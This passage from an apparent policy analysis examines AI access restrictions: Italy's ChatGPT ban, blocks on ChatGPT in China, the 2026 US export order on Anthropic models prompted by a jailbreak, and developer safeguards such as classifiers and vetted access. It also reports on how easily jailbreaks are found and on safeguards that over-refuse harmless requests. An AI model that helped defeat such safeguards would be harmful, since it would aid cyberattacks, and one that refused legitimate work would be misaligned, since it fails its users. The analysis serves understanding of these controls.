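Subtracting the change in the other countries removes anything that affected all four, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian activity would have changed as it did in the other countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked this by pretending that the ban had begun a week earlier, and found no effect.

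On an average day, about 23 per cent of the users recorded some coding output. The estimated effect of the ban was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.9 to +2.1 points, so there was no clear overall effect. However, the chance that an Italian user would close an issue (mark a reported bug or task as finished) on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 per cent.

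Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days without it, they were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output, but the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have wasted beginners' time with its mistakes, or distracted them. Models have become much better at programming since 2023, so a ban today could well have the opposite effect.

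The same researchers had earlier reported a far larger effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which found that output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Their sample was about 8,000 users, and the fall appeared only in software releases by users who had named an employer or other organisation. These users published a release on only about 2.4 per cent of days, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Three other measures of activity showed no significant change for these users, nor did any of the four for users without an organisation. Eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 per cent figure is no longer a good summary of the ban's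 effect.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, estimates that productivity fell 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. This is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's later result, whose 95 per cent range allows a fall of no more than about 4 per cent in the share of users who were active. Different measures of productivity may explain part of the disagreement. Together, the studies suggest that any overall loss was probably modest.

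A small average effect does not mean that the ban failed to stop people from using ChatGPT. Many programmers did not use it in the first place, and others could switch to a substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Let a be the share of programmers who relied on ChatGPT, s the share of those who kept their access or found an equally good substitute, and e the change in output for someone who did neither. The average effect is

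a(1 − s)e

If 30 per cent of programmers relied on ChatGPT, and half of them found another way to work while the other half lost a fifth of their output, average output across all programmers would fall by 3 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not reliably distinguish a fall that small from zero.

Italians looked for ways round the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the ban. Use of one type of connection to Tor, a network that hides where users are, was about 9 per cent higher that week. The increase in searches faded over the next three days. People may have given up or found a VPN, and the search data don't show which. The data also cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers.

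### ChatGPT in scientific papers from blocked countries

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied blocks that lasted much longer. They looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints (papers that scientists post online before publication) and compared countries where OpenAI offered the service with countries where it did not, including China, Russia and Iran.

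Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Researchers asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They applied the classifier to preprints posted up to March 2024. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6 per cent of preprints, with use 7.7 per cent higher in countries where ChatGPT was blocked. They concluded that the geographical restriction had been ineffective in science.

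The classifier makes some mistakes, but these don't seem to explain the gap. It wrongly flagged about 2 to 4.5 per cent of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. On the biology and medicine servers, the error rates were similar for both groups of countries. On the server for physics, mathematics and computing, the error rate was higher for countries with legal access, which would have narrowed the gap. Legal Chinese models are also unlikely to explain the gap, because it appeared before Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023.

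Use was higher in blocked countries, so the block did not come close to ending it, but the block may still have reduced it. More than 80 per cent of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and the rest of the world. Chinese scientists have an obvious reason to want help with English. If, for example, 30 per cent of their abstracts would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the block, and 20 per cent did with it, the block would have prevented a third of the use, even though Chinese scientists still used ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere.

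Bao and colleagues anticipated this objection by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in those with restrictions. This controls for part of the difference in demand, but Chinese scientists may also face stronger pressure to publish, or may work in fields that adopted ChatGPT sooner. The researchers never observe China without the block, so they cannot separate the block's effect from everything else particular to China.

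It is also unclear who got round the block. A co-author in another country could have polished the abstract legally, or a professional editor could have done it. Polishing an abstract takes only one request, so even a scientist with occasional, inconvenient access would count as a user. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who need a model all day, such as programmers.

A sudden change in the block would allow a better test. On 9 July 2024, OpenAI took further steps to stop API traffic from countries it did not support. Researchers could compare how use changed in China after that date with how it changed in unaffected countries, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did for Italy. They would need a newer classifier, since the words typical of AI text in 2023 may not identify text from later models.

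### How long a block keeps people out

Getting round a block takes some effort at the start, but the benefit continues for as long as the block lasts. Suppose a model saves a programmer five minutes a day and finding another way to reach it takes an hour. She recovers that hour after 12 working days. If she expects the block to end within a week, she will wait or use something else, but she has a good reason to get round one she expects to be permanent. A short block can therefore stop some people whom a permanent one would not, at least when evasion carries little risk of punishment.

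In Italy, any effect on programmers' output was largest in the first few days. Some people probably had no access for the whole four weeks, particularly at work, because many companies prohibit VPNs on their computers. In China, a block can last much longer for companies that have to protect confidential code or want a proper contract and invoices. Sending work through an anonymous reseller is a risk for these companies, although Qian reports that some accept it.

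A legal substitute can keep people from using a blocked model even if the block is easy to evade. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that the absence of ChatGPT and similar products encouraged Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own. As those models improve, more Chinese users have little to gain from Claude. The people still willing to deal with resellers are those who need Claude's best capabilities or want its answers for distillation, and Anthropic especially wants to exclude the second group.

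The resellers were still in business in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic began its identity checks. If the checks spread to most users, the cheapest sellers should find it harder to obtain accounts. They might then raise their prices, but they could also keep prices low by swapping in other models more often. Anyone tracking the checks' effect would therefore need to test the quality of the answers as well as record the price.

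## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's block on China let many people through, but an American government order of June 2026 led the company to shut out people it was still allowed to serve. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

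Commerce did not publish the order, but journalists saw copies of its two letters to Anthropic. Bloomberg quoted the first in a report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second. Much of the remaining information comes from Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

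| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign person, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers | Copy of the first letter; Anthropic |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce | Anthropic spokesperson |
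| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 | Copy of the second letter |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Anthropic; press reports |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive cyber security. The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

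On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the technique uncover a few minor software flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that Fable had also, in one instance, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said all eight other models it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious than Anthropic did. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak,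 but it named the models that it said could do the same, which makes its claim easier to test than the officials' version.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) suggests that the order also covered Mythos because American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given it to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A jailbreak of Fable does not explain why Mythos was included, since Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with.

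### An "is-informed" letter

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, Commerce can send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

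The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't count permanent residents as foreign. The order covered Anthropic's other foreign employees, so it may have kept some researchers away from the model whose safeguards the government wanted fixed.

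Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that these powers extended so far. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had long advised that remote use of cloud services was not an export. Lawyers later raised the same difficulty about the November rule on rented chips. Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would be the easiest to defend, but it would affect only foreign employees. To reach customers, Commerce had to treat the answers, or any use of the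 running model, as the export. Some answers might qualify, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a tool for cyberattacks could be such an item. Blocking every foreigner's harmless requests as well would make sense only if Fable's filters could not separate them from requests for controlled information, and the parties disagreed about whether the filters could.

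The worldwide scope was also hard to justify. The power concerning military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the letter required a licence for users in Canada as well as China. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for his evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether his department had skipped the consultation required by law before designating an emerging technology.

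Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left a court little reason to decide the legal questions. The November rule on rented chips also left them unresolved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removed the Biden-era control on model weights from the regulations. To restrict another model, Commerce would probably need a new rule or another letter.

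### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The photo ID checks it had introduced for some users in April would not have been enough, because a driving licence doesn't show nationality and someone with a foreign passport may be a permanent resident. Employees of business customers were even harder to check, because Anthropic sees the company's account and not the person behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign staff might also reach the models indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents.

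Cutting off Americans was over-compliance, but it may still have been the cheapest choice. Let V be the extra income from keeping permitted users on the two models, S the cost of screening, x the number of foreigners admitted by mistake and c the expected cost of each mistake. Screening is worthwhile if

V > S + xc

If 1 million foreigners try to get in and the check stops 99 per cent of them, it still admits 10,000. If each mistake has an expected cost, c, of $5,000, V must exceed $50 million plus the cost of screening. Anthropic did not know c, because Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties and nobody had ever applied such an order to a model. V was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and customers could still pay for Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect.

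Ignoring the order altogether would have been far more dangerous. In the decision rule g > m + w + p(F + R), the extra price m and the delay w are close to zero for a company that leaves its own service running. Suppose that doing so would earn Anthropic 100, but that it would face a penalty F of 200 and lose future permissions R worth 2,000 if caught. Officials would certainly notice, so p = 1 and defiance costs 2,200. A small reseller that gains 5 by selling Fable to a foreigner might face the same penalty, but with a 2 per cent chance of detection and no permissions to lose. Its expected cost is 4, so it goes ahead.

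The weakness of the legal case hardly changes this result. If Anthropic had thought a court was 90 per cent likely to reject the order, the expected penalty would have fallen from 200 to 20, but the total loss from defiance would still have been 2,020. A company that wins in court can still lose the goodwill of the officials who will review its next model. Anthropic also had to consider investors, because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion.

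Anthropic is willing to sue the government. It was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about limits on military use of its models (Fortune, 2026). But the Pentagon had by then turned to other suppliers, so Anthropic had less to lose in that case. In June, by contrast, it was negotiating with Commerce almost daily and had good reason to expect a settlement.

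The total shutdown helped the government by preventing resellers from using American accounts to pass Fable on to foreigners, as they do with other Claude models in China. It may also have helped Anthropic, because American customers who lost access had a reason to complain to Washington, although the company gave only the technical explanation for the shutdown.

### What the government got

The letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Commerce approved whole organisations, which avoided the need to check each person's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

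Fable 5's return had to wait for a new safeguard, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that Anthropic trained to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more of legitimate users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, government testers at CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did think that of the old safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model from everyone looks weaker.

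The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique and does not show how well Fable would resist a new one. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for official testing. These promises may matter more than the classifier, since they apply to models that Anthropic has not yet released. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after withdrawing the order. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on giving the model to more organisations at home and abroad. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

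The export order seems to have affected other developers too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Anthropic case was not the only reason for caution, because an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, and that probably influenced its decision.

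### What customers and allies lost

Customers went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that firms which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. This must have happened to some, particularly those whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. But few firms can have come to depend on Fable in three days, and most could return to Opus 4.8. The order would have done much more damage if the model had been in use for a year.

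The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for the organisations that had it, because they used it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. American organisations began to regain access on 26 June, while allied governments and companies had to wait. According to Semafor, European officials were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

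Some commentators expected customers to leave. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggested that countries might turn to Chinese AI instead. CEPA, another Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. However, looking for a supplier doesn't commit a customer to switching, and many firms that try a second supplier keep the first. Contracts and usage figures would be better evidence of a shift.

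### Will other countries build their own?

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued in August 2026 that the June order changed how other states should think about American AI, because it showed that the United States can withdraw frontier models without notice or published criteria, even from allies. These models are becoming useful for defending power grids, banks and government networks. A state that relies on American models could lose its best defensive tools while attackers still have open-weight models and misused accounts.

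The closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Other governments spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, including Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. Even the United States' European allies thought this worthwhile, because they never fully trusted American assurances about access.

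Few countries could copy that response by training their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. As a cheaper fallback, they recommend that a government store an open model's weights and run the model on domestic computers, for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Important services should also use at least two independent suppliers and practise switching between them.

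A simple calculation shows how such a fallback would weaken American control. Suppose that losing access would cost a state L, that a fallback would prevent a share s of the loss, and that the chance of a cut-off in any year is q. Paying h a year for the fallback is worthwhile if

qsL > h

With L at $2 billion, s at 0.6 and h at $50 million, the state should pay once q exceeds about 4 per cent. Many governments may have put q close to zero before June, and one well-publicised shutdown could easily have raised it above 4 per cent. A state that has paid would lose only $800 million in a cut-off, so threatening one gives Washington less influence over it. Using the power therefore encourages states to prepare, which makes later uses less effective.

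The fallback also has weaknesses. Even Kimi K3 lagged well behind the leading American models at hacking, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Most countries would have to import those chips, often from American companies under American export rules. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models as well. China could also stop its developers from publishing their best weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies rather than rely on a hosted service.

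Britain still depends on American models despite committing £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can run and test models at home, but only diplomacy can guarantee its access to the best American ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that export controls on AI models can shut a country out for months or years even if they eventually fail. They are responding to the objection that such controls are futile, and so nobody needs to fear them, because encryption controls collapsed by 2000 and open-weight models spread just as easily. The encryption rules support their argument, since by Lessig's account they held back commercial software while they lasted.

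Another objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make an older model good enough for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome that but think it unwise to plan on it, because the best models in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best models 18 months earlier.

The June order lasted less than three weeks, so critics could also dismiss it as an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and point to the new pre-release reviews of models. They admit they are generalising from a single case. The national programmes they describe also do not show that the order pushed states towards independence, since most of them began before June. It would be stronger evidence if governments increased their spending after the order, or started to demand guarantees of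 continued access in their contracts with American developers.

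## Safeguards and vetted access for models with dangerous capabilities

Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market partly by adding another safeguard. Developers also restrict their models without a government order. They make a model refuse dangerous requests, and some offer its most dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, an arrangement called vetted access. Skilled people still defeat safeguards, but doing so takes effort and time and may expose them. In cyber security, a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

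### Refusals, classifiers, bans and vetting

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyber security, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's layers of protection.

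Refusal training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking prompts written to get past safeguards, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the prompts were aimed at earlier models.

Classifiers screen answers as well as requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about hacking or biology for a slower, more thorough model, which can block the answer. Safeguards, like checks on exported chips, compound only if they fail independently, so OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's refusals to make the two less likely to fail on the same request.

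OpenAI monitors accounts for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to get forbidden help. It can then make the model more cautious for that user, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI admits this is "a coarse tool", because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

Vetted access loosens the other safeguards for approved users. A security team often has to build a working attack to find out whether a reported flaw is serious, and a model that refuses every request to build an attack can't help with this work.

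### How OpenAI and Anthropic grant access

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cyber security, for teams that search for new flaws or test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. OpenAI verifies users' identity, monitors their use and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, which make it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account.

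OpenAI first released Astra to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete security work with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
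|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an attack to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | not given | 3.5% |

Astra therefore gives ordinary customers almost no help with the first kind of work but nearly always helps vetted ones. Even vetted Blue users rarely get help with the advanced requests, but in August a Daybreak Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 per cent of them. OpenAI opened its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

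Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It had reason to be careful. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, according to Anthropic, a preview of the company's most advanced model had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

### Measuring safeguards in hours of expert work

AISI, the British institute that helped to test Kimi K3, asks experts to defeat a model's safeguards and records how long they take. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of harmful request. AISI has found one in every system it has tested, but the search is taking longer for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, it took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. That increase may not apply to hacking or to other developers'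 models.

In April 2026, AISI reported that its experts had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the changes worked.

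Six hours of expert work at $200 an hour costs $1,200, which a state could easily afford. Even 40 times as much work would cost only $48,000. A novice may fail however long he tries, because he doesn't know what an expert would try. But if an expert publishes or sells a working technique, the novice can use it immediately, until the developer notices and repairs the weakness. The time a developer takes to repair a safeguard therefore matters as well as the time an expert takes to defeat it. OpenAI has a rapid-response team on duty around the clock for this purpose.

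The number of hours also depends on what the testers can see. OpenAI hired four private companies to test Astra and let them see which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search, which could also read the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about eight days on 1,000 of them. These results suggest that Astra is harder to defeat than GPT-5.5 was, but they come from the developer and don't include a number of expert hours to compare with AISI's six.

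### Failed attempts leave a trace

An attacker who uses a model on its developer's servers leaves a record of every attempt, including the failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, leads the developer to close the account with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

s/(s + d)

Suppose d is 0.05. A novice with s = 0.001 has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before the account closes, while an expert with s = 0.05 has a 50 per cent chance. With ten accounts that the developer failed to link, the novice's chance would rise to about 18 per cent and the expert's to over 99 per cent. False accounts and resellers therefore make account closures less protective, even when the model's refusals are good.

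Monitoring can also catch an attacker whose requests the model did not refuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group had already broken into a few of its targets before it was detected, but the detection gave Anthropic evidence about who was responsible and how they worked.

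A ban does little harm to a state group, since it can open new accounts or use another model. A security company that depends on Daybreak has far more to lose. In the decision rule, R (the value of future permissions) is small for the state group and large for the company. Vetting works best on people who already had good reasons to behave, although it also helps identify who is using an approved account.

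When an attacker runs a model on his own computers, nobody can close his account, so d = 0. The formula then gives a chance of 1 of eventual success to anyone, even a novice, who keeps trying and has any chance of succeeding on each attempt.

### How long until open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model gives attackers this kind of private copy, and they can often remove its refusals. Vetted access to a closed model therefore delays attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same things.

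For cyber tasks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that this period is four to seven months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the period "preparation time" for defenders. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June, matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 on short tests of particular skills. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

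Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with DeepSeek.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI had models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

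Kimi K3 completed the attack once, about three months after the first closed models did. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, one success is not clearly worse than two or three, so on this test the open-weight model may have caught up with April's best models in less than AISI's figure of four months.

But the simulated network was an easy target, with deliberate weaknesses, nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gave it access. The model was much further behind at turning a known flaw into a working attack, scoring 32 per cent on the test of Chrome flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on the same test, although OpenAI worried that Astra might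 have seen some of the material in training. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 newer flaws.

If the lag of four to seven months also applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this sort of extrapolation. It based its estimate on comparisons with closed models released up to February 2026, before the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate is not a prediction of how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

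### What defenders have to do in the meantime

The head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers have a comparable model. They need time to get access (a), find the flaws (f), repair them (r) and install the repairs (i). With a lag of L months, they finish in time if

a + f + r + i < L

Suppose defenders need one month to get access to the model, one to find flaws, one to fix them and two to install the fixes. That takes five months, so they finish two months early if attackers get a comparable model after seven months, and one month late if attackers get one after four. Slow approval wastes some of the time that restricting the model was meant to give defenders.

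Defenders also have to repair the flaws that attackers would later find. If they repair 60 per cent of those flaws, and 80 per cent of the affected computers receive the repairs, they remove 48 per cent of the danger. Finding more flaws would not help the computers that never receive the repairs.

Defenders have used these models to find and repair many software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software used by EU institutions, all of which now have public repairs. A wider review used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The high confirmation rate matters because false alarms waste the time of the few people who can repair the software. In Poland, the national response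 team CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed.

OpenAI has also used its models to repair open-source software. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that GPT-6 Cyber developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and that all the flaws have been patched. TechCrunch described the work more cautiously, as preparing patches for 948 potential issues. The search cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per issue.

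Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two newer OpenAI tools that address part of this problem, one by writing patches and the other by testing whether a patch blocks the attack. Engineers still review the patches before accepting them, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version. Counts of flaws found and patches written don't include installation, which may be the slowest step for a hospital or a water company with old equipment and few technical staff.

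### Refused work and favoured firms

Safeguards also block legitimate work. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards with harmful and harmless requests, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2 per cent and 99 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because most people who ask about biology mean no harm, a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 biology questions are harmful and that both models perform as they did in the test. Astra would refuse about 83 harmful questions and 465 harmless ones, so 85 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. It would refuse about 17 more harmful questions than Sol, and 366 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if a single answer might help somebody make a weapon, but not if the harmful questions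 were fairly trivial. Harmless questions may be easier to recognise in ordinary use than in the test, so Astra might refuse fewer of them than this estimate suggests.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber security defenders, whom the safeguards are supposed to help, were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection with security. It promises to make the safeguards more precise and offers Daybreak to defenders in the meantime.

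Vetting also favours the firms that pass it. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, which had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks. OpenAI chose to publish his comment, so the result may not be typical, but a rival without access would struggle to match such an advantage. One of OpenAI's criteria for approval is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably helps large, well-known companies. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it approves, since it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

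In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part. NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland also have access. This weakens the charge that only a few favoured companies benefit, but the number of participants does not show how many applicants OpenAI turned down or how long the others waited.

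Some researchers object that even Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right about tasks that open-weight models already do well, because refusing a defender protects nobody. Their case is weaker where closed models are still far ahead, as they were in July at turning known flaws into working attacks. Developers could therefore test each new open-weight model and relax their restrictions on the tasks where it has caught up.

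## Measuring how strong a partial control is

The safeguards on a closed model are useful for about as long as it takes an open-weight model to catch up, so it is natural to measure their strength in months. A ban on chips is more naturally measured by leakage, the smuggled share of the chips that Chinese companies have or want. Researchers have to infer the total amount smuggled from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

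### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Every smuggled chip must leave the legal trade and then reach a buyer in China, so researchers can count chips at either point and should get roughly the same answer.

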